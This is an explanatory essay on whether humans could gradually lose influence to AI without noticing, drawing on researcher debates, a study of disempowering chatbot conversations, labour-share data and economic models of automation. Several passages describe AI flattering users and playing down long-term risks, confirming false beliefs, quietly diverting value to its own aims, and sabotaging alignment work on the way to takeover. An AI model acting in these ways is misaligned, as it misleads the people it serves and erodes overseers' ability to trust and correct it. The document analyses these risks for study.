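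Byrnes also questioned whether an aligned AI would push a warning on someone who didn't want it, because people have conflicting preferences. A minister may want to keep power in the long run but also to avoid controversy this year, or to avoid questioning a cherished belief. If a plan has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can change what the minister wants by emphasising either. An AI that respects the minister's immediate wishes is still following the minister's preferences, even if the minister ends up miserable or dead.

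Developers could instead build AI that prioritizes the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers. Such an AI would also change its users by design, which is a problem if alignment is meant to keep people in control. And people who are not yet wise would decide whether to use it. He reached no firm conclusion and left open the possibility that whoever builds the most powerful AI will happen to be unusually wise.

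David Krueger, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", thought people wouldn't have time for advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he wrote, it would be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks while people think. Greenblatt replied that his argument only required people to ask for advice at all. A board could let AI make every business decision and still ask it once a year whether the board was about to lose control. That seems right, because an occasional question takes very little time. Krueger's objection applies more strongly to acting on the answer, since a company that slows down to keep people in charge loses time every day.

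### Leaders who serve their institutions

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI for advice, and Kulveit asked who "we" were. Kulveit argues that chief executives and prime ministers have much less freedom than Greenblatt's objection assumes. They serve the institution they nominally lead, try not to harm citizens or shareholders too egregiously, pursue some interests of their own, and respond to pressure from all sides. In return they get status, money and a share of the power. He thinks they mostly accept this bargain subconsciously, so they sincerely believe in what they are doing.

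If Kulveit is right, a leader might never ask whether the institution is disempowering people, and one who did ask might still side with the institution.

He also imagined what a helpful, honest and harmless adviser might tell a worried user. It would confirm that the user is on a path to gradual disempowerment and say that avoiding it requires massive reform of the government. It would then decline to explain how to destabilise the government, because this would be illegal and AI systems aligned with the government are watching, and would offer mental health advice instead.

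In this example, the user asks the right question and gets a true answer. The adviser fails only when the user wants to act. Kulveit's joke is therefore a good argument that honest advice might not be enough, but it gives no reason to think that people would miss the decline. A government could go further and stop advisers from answering the question at all. People would then lack the information, although they might infer something from the refusal to answer.

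In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that government AI has to be aligned with somebody. If it serves the state in general, politicians will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Greenblatt likewise thought leaders would be too savvy to put an AI in charge of an organisation and tell it to serve the organisation's mission instead of them.

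Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal authority can outlast real power. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say over how much it collects or where the money goes. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud also mentioned kings who became figureheads.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight. The commenter added that some aristocrats changed their minds after reading writers such as Voltaire. The history of monarchy therefore supports Kulveit's view of institutions, but it is poor evidence for an unnoticed decline because most of these rulers knew that others wanted their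 power. They either lacked the force to keep it or came to agree that they should give it up.

### People with nothing to bargain with

Most people, who don't run a country or an AI company, would have more trouble acting on good advice. Greenblatt later suggested giving everyone an AI representative, and he thought this would mostly solve the problem if it helped people use the power they currently have. A critic asked what this representative would do for a manual worker whose job a robot can do better. The worker has little money and no valuable labour to withhold, so the AI can explain the situation perfectly and still have no good option to recommend.

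Another commenter wondered whether the AI representatives would be equally capable. If a citizen has one modest AI and the government runs tens of thousands of much better ones, the government's AIs may persuade the citizen's. Honest advice would then fail, because the citizen's adviser would pass on whatever the government wanted people to believe.

A third compared AI advisers with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments have received for decades without doing enough about climate change. Fabien Roger, who had debated the paper with Raymond Douglas, replied that the panel's findings on the current path were much less gloomy than the comparison suggested. The comparison still shows that governments can ask for expert advice, broadly accept it and still act slowly.

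Powerful people might also decide that the warning isn't worth acting on. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who knowingly accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which an AI takes over and does as it pleases. Each person who takes such a deal makes it harder for others to refuse, because those others need power in the short term to have any in the long term.

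### When following good advice transfers power

If people do ask an AI adviser, believe it and act on its advice, they may lose influence to the adviser itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk, so it changes the world only when a person does what it recommends. The model's influence coefficient is the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. Following the advice makes this fraction larger later.

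For example, a minister might begin by following AI advice on 10% of decisions. The advice works well, so each year the minister starts following it on a quarter of the decisions still made without it. The share rises to about 33% after one year and 79% after five. The minister may be doing a better job and feel no loss.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee no matter what the adviser says. Its measure of disempowerment combines how far the adviser has already steered the world with how much of that guarantee the person has lost, and subtracts a credit if the adviser is benevolent. The credit matters because a minister who relies on a good adviser is much better off than one who relies on a bad one. But relying on either leaves the minister less able to get a good result if the advice later turns bad.

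Duvenaud expects something similar in politics. He told Wiblin that politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for AI. They already depend on human advisers, and AI may help them represent voters better in the short run, so voters would have little reason to object.

Davidson doesn't think this is a problem if the AI is aligned. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to let a better decision-maker take over could be a grave mistake. On that view, the minister has noticed the change and made a good choice. Someone who values human control for its own sake would disagree, and more honest advice wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

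### People who prefer a flattering adviser

Davidson also made the best case he could for the scenario he doubts. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for different customers. The AI is somewhat misaligned, though not trying to take over, and spends part of what it produces on aims that people would consider worthless. Those who use it still get ahead of those who don't.

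They then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI deserves rights or should succeed humanity, while others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. They don't want to hear that they are squandering humanity's future, so most choose AI that answers accurately on subjects they can check but misleadingly plays down long-term risks.

A minority still uses truthful AI, but most people deny that it is more truthful and treat its warnings as attacks on their status. They ignore rigorous studies showing that their own AI is worse at finding the truth. AI developers do less research on what people are losing because the results would make them look bad, and they increasingly stop offering truthful AI on some topics. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value to its own aims.

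Davidson gives several reasons why elites wouldn't stop this. There are hundreds of elites, they distrust one another, and they have only a weak selfish reason to act because they don't expect to die. Their AI advisers can't easily vouch for one another either. To check that a rival's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would have to inspect the rival AI's training data and code. The rival won't allow this because it can't be sure that the inspecting AI won't pass on its secrets.

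The objection fails in this scenario mainly at its second step, because people can get good advice but reject it or choose an adviser that tells them what they want to hear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, anyone who wants to see what is happening can do so. The failure is therefore closer to what Jared Diamond calls psychological denial than to missing a decline that is too slow to perceive.

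Competition also creates much of the demand for flattering AI. People want AI to reassure them because they are already doing something that competition rewards and that they would find hard to defend without reassurance. If an agreement removed the reward, they would have less reason to deceive themselves about the danger.

Davidson found the scenario coherent but unlikely on this scale. Culture often changes radically because older generations die, and he doesn't expect that to happen here. He also found it harder to believe that people wouldn't see the danger and try hard to coordinate if everyone were going to die.

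He then supposed that developers had solved alignment completely. They could still sell flattering AI because customers liked it, and avoid admitting this even to themselves, which could leave their own staff without a truthful adviser. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still didn't consider it a large threat. AI has to be truthful when customers can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful AI, and companies could use it internally whatever they sold.

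The last of these arguments is the strongest. The first is less well supported, because his own best case describes AI that is honest only about what people can check.

Even if most people chose flattering advisers, the rest could keep some influence. Paul Christiano has made a related argument about people who care little about the long term. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and uses all of them to shape the future, while people control 99% and use only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI might get about 10% of the influence instead of 1%, but people would keep the rest. A commenter applied this to advice and estimated that if only 1% of people listened properly, human control might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing. Davidson found this less reassuring in his best case, because such a small minority could lose a vote on how to use the universe's resources.

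### What an unnoticed decline would require

The objection considerably weakens the idea that people would miss the whole decline. Once capable and honest advisers are widely available, the people in charge could remain unaware only if they didn't ask or didn't believe the answer. Byrnes and Davidson show how this might happen, but their examples involve people who avoid or reject a truth they could easily have learned.

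The other possibility is that the AI isn't honest. This fits Part I of Christiano's "What failure looks like" better than "Gradual Disempowerment", which is meant to work without misaligned AI. "Gradual Disempowerment" then has to rely on people who prefer flattery, people who approve of the change, or competition. Krueger and Greenblatt went on to argue about competition, using a model of two rival teams, one of which insists on keeping humans in charge.

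Misalignment that is bad enough to mislead people but too mild to make AI seize power might not last, either. Davidson expects people to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If these systems are reasonably well aligned, they should help align later ones. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger becomes an ordinary AI takeover. If they are indifferent and do whatever earns a good score, without hiding the results afterwards, he thinks people would probably notice. He admits that a middle level of misalignment could persist, perhaps because it is very hard to specify what people would want on reflection.

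The objection is weakest in the years before AI advisers become that good. The critic who asked about the manual worker also argued that advisers can't make up for a person's lack of skill and attention until AI can replace most workers. Before then, governments and large companies would get more out of the same AI because they have expert staff and more time for the problem. Ordinary people could therefore miss the early part of the decline and get excellent advice only when they had little bargaining power left.

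## Can a slow loss of influence really go unnoticed?

No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so nobody can observe directly whether people would notice. But researchers have studied how people perceive other slow changes and how individuals behave when they let AI make decisions for them.

### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

Weather is a useful comparison because people talk about it constantly and thermometers record how much it has changed. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets containing words about the weather in each county each week, as a measure of how remarkable people found the temperature. Because temperatures had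 changed more in some counties and seasons than in others since the 1980s, they could compare people who were new to an unusual temperature with people who had already had years of it.

People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect faded when the weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a temperature 3°C below the 1980s average drew extra tweets at first, but none after about five consecutive years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. They got used to hot, humid weather even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

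People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying better heaters. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and still did after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on something that still made them unhappy, which is close to the "vague sense that something has gone wrong" in Christiano's 2019 essay.

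People who judge their influence against a moving baseline could underestimate how much they have lost. Suppose their influence starts at 100 and falls by 1 point a year, and everyone compares the present with five years ago. After ten years they have lost 10 points but perceive a loss of 5. After 50 years they have lost 50 points and still perceive a loss of 5. Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation for the American climate in the 21st century, assuming high emissions. The country gets much hotter, but about a quarter of the years would seem cooler than expected when judged against the moving baseline.

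Shifting baselines could help to hide a decline that takes several decades, but a faster one would be harder to miss. If influence fell by 10 points a year, people would perceive a loss of 50 after only five years. Shifting baselines would therefore do little to hide the decline in Christiano's 2021 story, where the world becomes unrecognisable in about three years.

### Making a gradual change look sudden

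How people learn about a slow change also affects how large it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told more than 700 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The two sets of data had equally strong trends, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account of the project.

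Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports average ratings of 7.5 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph. With data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the experiments, the effect was 0.4 standard deviations, so a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

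In another experiment with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought the pattern clearly changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts, because the underlying trend was gradual. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more. A yes-or-no display can therefore make people take a change more seriously without making them better at judging its size.

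Both groups noticed the change, since even an average of 6.6 out of 10 suggests people thought the town had a problem. But they saw 80 years of data on one page, which is very different from living through those years. Liu and colleagues also left the question of whether stronger impressions lead to action to future research.

Some losses of influence would be yes-or-no changes however they were graphed. A town's traffic court either has a human judge or it doesn't. A factory might replace 400 people in a week. Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to than average temperatures, and mass layoffs might be too.

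In other respects, influence is harder to track than the weather. Anyone who doubts their memory of past winters can look up the temperatures, but no instrument measures how much a government depends on its citizens, and researchers have only begun to propose indicators. Companies that profit from replacing people can also pay for advertising and lobbying to sway opinion about the change. And people can remark on something every day without understanding it. Moore and colleagues found some evidence, which they describe as preliminary, that recent local temperatures affect whether people believe in climate change.

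### What happens when people let a chatbot decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

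They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is just scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above nature when that isn't what she believes, or write a public comment on her behalf that misstates her position.

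A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort someone's beliefs if the AI confirms a delusion or invents information. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it unless the human chose "severe".

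Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

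Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users had visibly acted against their own values or judgement. Some had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave above-average ratings.

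People often noticed when AI had led them to do something they regretted, but not when it had led them to believe something false. This is partly because someone who recognises a belief as false no longer holds it. The difference also suggests that bad experiences would correct some kinds of disempowerment much better than others. Someone who sends a bad message to an ex-partner gets a reply within hours, but someone who is mistaken about who controls the government might never get such clear evidence of the mistake.

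Most users who let Claude decide for them did so without being tricked. They asked questions like "what should I do?" and accepted the answers with little resistance. They presumably knew they were asking Claude to decide, even if they didn't think about what this might do to them over time. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with them, which supports Davidson's suggestion that people may prefer an adviser who tells them what they want to hear.

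Training might not correct the problem. AI companies train chatbots with preference models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, with Claude's help, that were meant to get a chatbot to disempower the user. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model to choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as answers picked at random.

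Disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Users might have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

The study by Sharma and colleagues can't show whether a society is losing influence. Under its definition, a worker who loses her job to software, understands exactly why, and responds according to her values is not disempowered. Software development was among the safest topics and appeared in about 40% of the conversations, but it is also paid work. If programmers lose their bargaining power, some of that loss may come through conversations that the study counts as harmless. Sharma and colleagues write that the scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment" could happen with or without much of the disempowerment they measured.

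They see a closer connection to Part I of Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which people can no longer perceive the world accurately or judge it by their own values. But their rates describe separate conversations. A thousand people with different delusions might have little effect on politics, while a mild misconception shared by half the voters could decide an election.

### Worried, but about what?

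Surveys suggest that the public is not oblivious to AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

In a Pew report from earlier in 2025, 55% of American adults and 57% of AI experts wanted more control, so this wish doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

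People can want more control without recognising gradual disempowerment. Someone might want it because a chatbot has replaced their bank's helpline, or because an employer used AI to reject their job application. Among people in the June survey who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. Kulveit and colleagues share this sensible worry, but it doesn't include their central claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people. A pollster could test whether respondents believe that claim by asking if the government would still listen to citizens if it didn't need their taxes or labour.

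A respondent can also say they want control without giving anything up. The same person might refuse to pay more for a bank with human staff, and the question doesn't test whether they would.

The 2025 polls may have helped make this worry common knowledge, which would make it easier for people to act together on AI. But people with different worries would still find it hard to agree on what to do.

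### Employee pay falls below half of US income

Official statistics already show one possible sign of declining human influence. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the Commerce Department reported that employees' pay and benefits fell in the third quarter to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from everything the country produces. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

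"Gradual Disempowerment" says that labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. The share can be calculated in several ways, so a figure ten points lower from less than two years later would not by itself show that workers had lost ten points.

The Labor Department's version, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This version covers only the business sector and credits self-employed people with wages for their work, according to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site. In February, Fortune (2026) published a third figure, the accounting firm KPMG's estimate that employee pay was 61.9% of GDP.

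A made-up economy shows how all three kinds of figure can be correct. Suppose its total income is 100 and employees earn 50, so their share is 50%. The government pays 12 of the 50, and the total also includes 10 in rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Without those two amounts, the business sector's income is 78. Its employees earn 38, and statisticians count 5 of what self-employed people make as wages, so labour's share of the business sector is 43 out of 78, or 55%. If 17 of the original 100 only covers wear and tear on buildings and machines, employees earn 50 of the remaining 83, or 60%.

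Fortune's figure is probably of this last kind, even though the article calls it a share of GDP. Gross domestic income and GDP measure the same total in two ways, so employees can't have earned about 51% of one and 62% of the other.

| Measure | Whose pay it includes | Share of what | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Employees | All domestic income | Above 50% in every year since 1929 | 49.6% (third quarter) |
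| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees and the self-employed | Business output | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter) |
| KPMG, in Fortune | Employees | GDP, but probably excluding wear and tear | 66.6% (1982) | 61.9% (published in February) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for 2000 comes from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*. All three measures have fallen, but the latest figure is a record low on only some of them. Fortune notes that labour's share has been lower before on KPMG's measure.

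The 60% figure for labour's share in "Gradual Disempowerment" is plausible on KPMG's measure but not on the bureau's, which had already fallen to about 54% when the paper came out in early 2025. So even researchers warning about a loss of economic power could describe labour's share as stable while a leading official measure was near its record low.

Many people noticed the fall in 2026. CBS News covered it in *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*. In a social media post quoted by Fortune, KPMG's chief economist, Diane Swonk, wrote that a chart of pay and profits still haunted her and that a friend calls it the "revolution chart". Workers also had a more direct reason to be unhappy, since their hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter. In "Gradual Disempowerment", by contrast, people's incomes rise, which distracts them from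 their shrinking share.

### Why the cause is still in dispute

Most of the decline in the US labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, happened too early for AI to explain it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) that the share was between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.8% lower than a year earlier, which implies it was about 53.8% in spring 2025. On these figures, workers lost about ten percentage points between 2001 and spring 2025, and one more in the following year.

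The change in that last year was more than twice as fast as the average before it, which might be an early effect of AI or an ordinary fluctuation. Profits can change a lot in a few months, and Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Crosby also reports that unemployment was still relatively low. If AI had already replaced a large part of the workforce, unemployment would probably be higher, though some people might have moved to worse-paid jobs.

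AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing anybody. Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and pays its workers 50. A boom in AI chips then adds 10, of which chip workers get 2 and shareholders get 8. Workers now receive 52 out of 110, or about 47%, even though they all still have jobs and earn more in total. Now suppose that companies in another economy replace some of their workers with AI, and pay falls from 50 to 47 while total income stays at 100. Labour's share is about the same in both economies, but only workers in the second have lost much of their power to disrupt production by striking.

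Other explanations have nothing to do with AI. Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, a summary of a column by the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip, lists weaker unions and globalisation alongside technological change and the AI boom. In another speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, Barr pointed out that the internet probably increased inequality because it helped accountants more than construction workers. Technology can therefore change who earns what without making human work unnecessary.

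The United States has measured this decline for decades and published the results every quarter, which makes it unusually easy to notice, but people still disagree about what it means. A voter who has seen the 49.6% figure could reasonably ask for stronger unions, higher tariffs or a tax on AI companies, and would need to know the cause of the decline to choose between them.

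## Can competition hold people to a course they all see is bad?

David Krueger's model of competition has two teams, each made up of people and AI, with the people in charge at the start. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same, but only on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in charge.

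If the two teams have equally good AI, B can never beat A, because A's AI can copy any plan B's AI is allowed to choose. At best, the condition doesn't put B at a disadvantage and the teams tie. If it puts B at any disadvantage, B loses everything, even if everyone on both teams understands the situation perfectly.

### Paying once or paying for ever

Ryan Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive. If both can, a small disadvantage leaves B with slightly less power than A instead of none. He also suggested giving B's AI a less demanding instruction, to get B's people as much power as they can expect, without requiring certainty.

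He then applied the model to two AI companies, A and B. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so it starts with an even chance of being in the lead.

If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power in all the same ways as A's. It only has to use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive, and eventually use its resources as people wish. B therefore still has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

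If developers haven't solved alignment, B might stop for a month to work on it. B then stays ahead only if it led by more than a month to begin with, which is true in a third of cases (two of the six months in the range). Greenblatt gives the month of work a one-in-two chance of success. B's people therefore win and stay in charge one time in six, down from one in two.

That is a large loss, but Greenblatt doesn't think gradual disempowerment is a good name for it. In his version, people lose because B couldn't align its AI and A's people didn't care about staying in control. If A's people had cared, the two companies could have tried to agree on a pause.

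Greenblatt identified the main disagreement as whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or continually. The difference is large under his own numbers. If each new generation of AI needs another month of safety work, B has a one-in-six chance of still being ahead after two generations and no chance after three. These odds leave out the risk that the safety work fails. The difference is also large if both companies can survive. A single loss of 20% of its power leaves B with 44% of the total, while losing 1% a week relative to A leaves it with 37% after a year and 7% after five.

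Greenblatt expects aligning AI to be only a temporary competitive disadvantage, because AI that is aligned well enough can help align its successors. Krueger expects the disadvantage to last, because even the owners of a perfectly aligned system can't know it is aligned without expensive checks, and anyone willing to release a system that merely seems fine will get ahead of them. He also imagines an AI telling its owner, "I can build a successor that will make you win, but it has only a 90% chance of being aligned." The owner might well accept, but after accepting ten such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%.

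Another participant in the discussion imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the other employs ten AI workers. Investors would presumably prefer the second. Greenblatt accepted that people might lose their jobs, but said that a person can own a company without working there. He estimated that feeding everybody costs about 1% of the world's output, and expected this share to fall as the economy grows.

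This suggests that some kinds of human control would be a much greater competitive disadvantage than others. Supporting human owners takes a shrinking share of a growing economy, but waiting for people to check decisions could become a bigger handicap, because each hour of waiting wastes more work as AI gets faster.

### Why well-informed firms still automate too much

Krueger's model assumes that those who hold back lose by it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive a similar trap from ordinary business decisions. In their model, firms replace workers with AI even though they all know that people without wages buy less.

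Suppose seven identical firms pay workers 100 for each job, and AI can do the same job for 30. A firm saves 70 by automating a job. The displaced worker recovers 30 of the lost wages elsewhere, perhaps from a new job, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. Because the seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the job loses only 5, and its rivals lose the other 30.

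Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from 0 for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. A firm that counts only its own lost sales gains 65 from automating each job, before this cost, so it automates 65% of its jobs. Firms that decided together would count every firm's lost sales and stop at 35%.

If all seven firms stop at 35% automation, each makes about 6 more per job than if none had automated. If all seven go to 65%, each makes less than 2 more. But a firm that stayed at 35% while the other six went to 65% would end up about 3 worse off than before AI arrived. Each firm's best choice is 65% whatever the others do, so learning more about their plans would not change that choice.

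Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume "full transparency", meaning that every firm can see how layoffs reduce everyone's sales. A lack of information therefore does not cause the trap in their model. Owners lose as well as workers, unlike in a scenario where the rich knowingly profit from everyone else's decline.

When all jobs are equally easy to automate, the trap can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose automating a job saves a firm 20 but costs the industry 50 in sales. With two firms, each bears 25 of the loss, so neither automates. With three, each bears about 17, so they all automate every job and end up 30 worse off per job. More competition makes the result worse, and so does cheaper AI. If AI cost nothing to run, even two firms would automate everything.

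More productive AI doesn't help either. A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did can take customers from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. But when every firm does this, no firm gains customers.

### Which remedies work in the model

The table applies the formulas in *The AI Layoff Trap* to the example with seven firms.

| Remedy | Jobs that firms automate | Best for the firms together |
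|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Giving workers half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Retraining, so that workers recover 65% of lost wages | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 30 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining does reduce the problem, and in this example halves the gap, because workers who find good new jobs keep buying things.

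An agreement among all seven firms would get them to 35%, but each would make more money by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also point out that a firm can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI is doing.

The tax works because it charges each firm for the 30 that its decision costs the others. A tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals would never see. But if only one country had such a tax, firms might automate abroad, so governments might have to coordinate too. The trap passes the agreement test as long as someone can enforce the agreement.

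This result depends heavily on several assumptions. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, automation would increase sales and firms would automate too little. The basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products matters less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, under realistic assumptions, such spending reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If owners in the example spent half of their profits this way, the same fraction that workers spend, firms would still automate about 61% of their jobs, when 35% would be best for them together.

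The model also assumes that firms need human customers. In Critch's production web, companies increasingly trade with one another, so they could lose their human customers without losing much money. Layoffs would then no longer hurt the firms, which would weaken the trap. But people would be in more danger, because the firms would have less reason to care whether anyone could afford their products.

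*The AI Layoff Trap* says the telltale sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs. In the United States, profits instead reached a record share of national income in the third quarter of 2026. The paper says it identifies a weakness in the economy, not a crisis that has already begun.

### When the players are few and meet again

Firms in the layoff trap choose only once, but Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the leaders of the main AI companies and countries would face the same choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. He adds that there are only a few such companies and countries, that governments can regulate companies, and that truthful AI could help everyone negotiate.

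In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, two countries get 3 a year each if both keep people in charge and 2 each if both hand over to AI. A country that hands over alone gets 4. Suppose each country promises to keep people in charge until the other hands over, and to hand over permanently after that. A country that breaks the promise gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year, so it will keep the promise if it values each year at least half as much as the year before.

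This calculation assumes that the other side can retaliate. Suppose instead that a country that breaks the promise has a 25% chance of pulling so far ahead that it gets 4 every year from then on. The countries then cooperate only if they care at least two-thirds as much about each year as about the year before. If the chance is 50%, they won't cooperate however patient they are.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt for a similar reason that repeated interaction would save the firms in their model. Automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards doesn't undo what it did, and a firm that waits loses customers in the meantime. Cheating is also harder to detect when there are many firms.

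In reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors raised another difficulty. Countries that would all gain by cooperating still have to decide how to divide the gains. If two rivals freeze AI development today, the leader keeps its lead. Both can want to stop and still fail to agree on when, because the country behind might refuse a freeze until it has caught up, and by then the leader might no longer accept one.

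Davidson raised several other obstacles to coordination when he argued against his own view. Leaders may refuse a good deal because they think the other side is wicked, as he suggests has happened between Israel and the Palestinians. The most reliable way to guarantee a promise might be to give AI control of the armed forces, which leaders would be reluctant to do. He still expects power to be concentrated enough to make coordination fairly easy. Even if coordination fails, he thinks leaders could sit out the competition in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI had won. That would work only if the AI still handed it over, so this fallback, like Greenblatt's reply to Krueger, depends on solving alignment.

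### How countries saved the ozone layer

Countries have sometimes agreed to stop doing something profitable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of production and use of the substances the treaty controls.

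The United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over the Montreal Protocol, because it stood to gain from complying even if no other country did. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits of acting alone at more than $1 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would be greater still if other countries joined.

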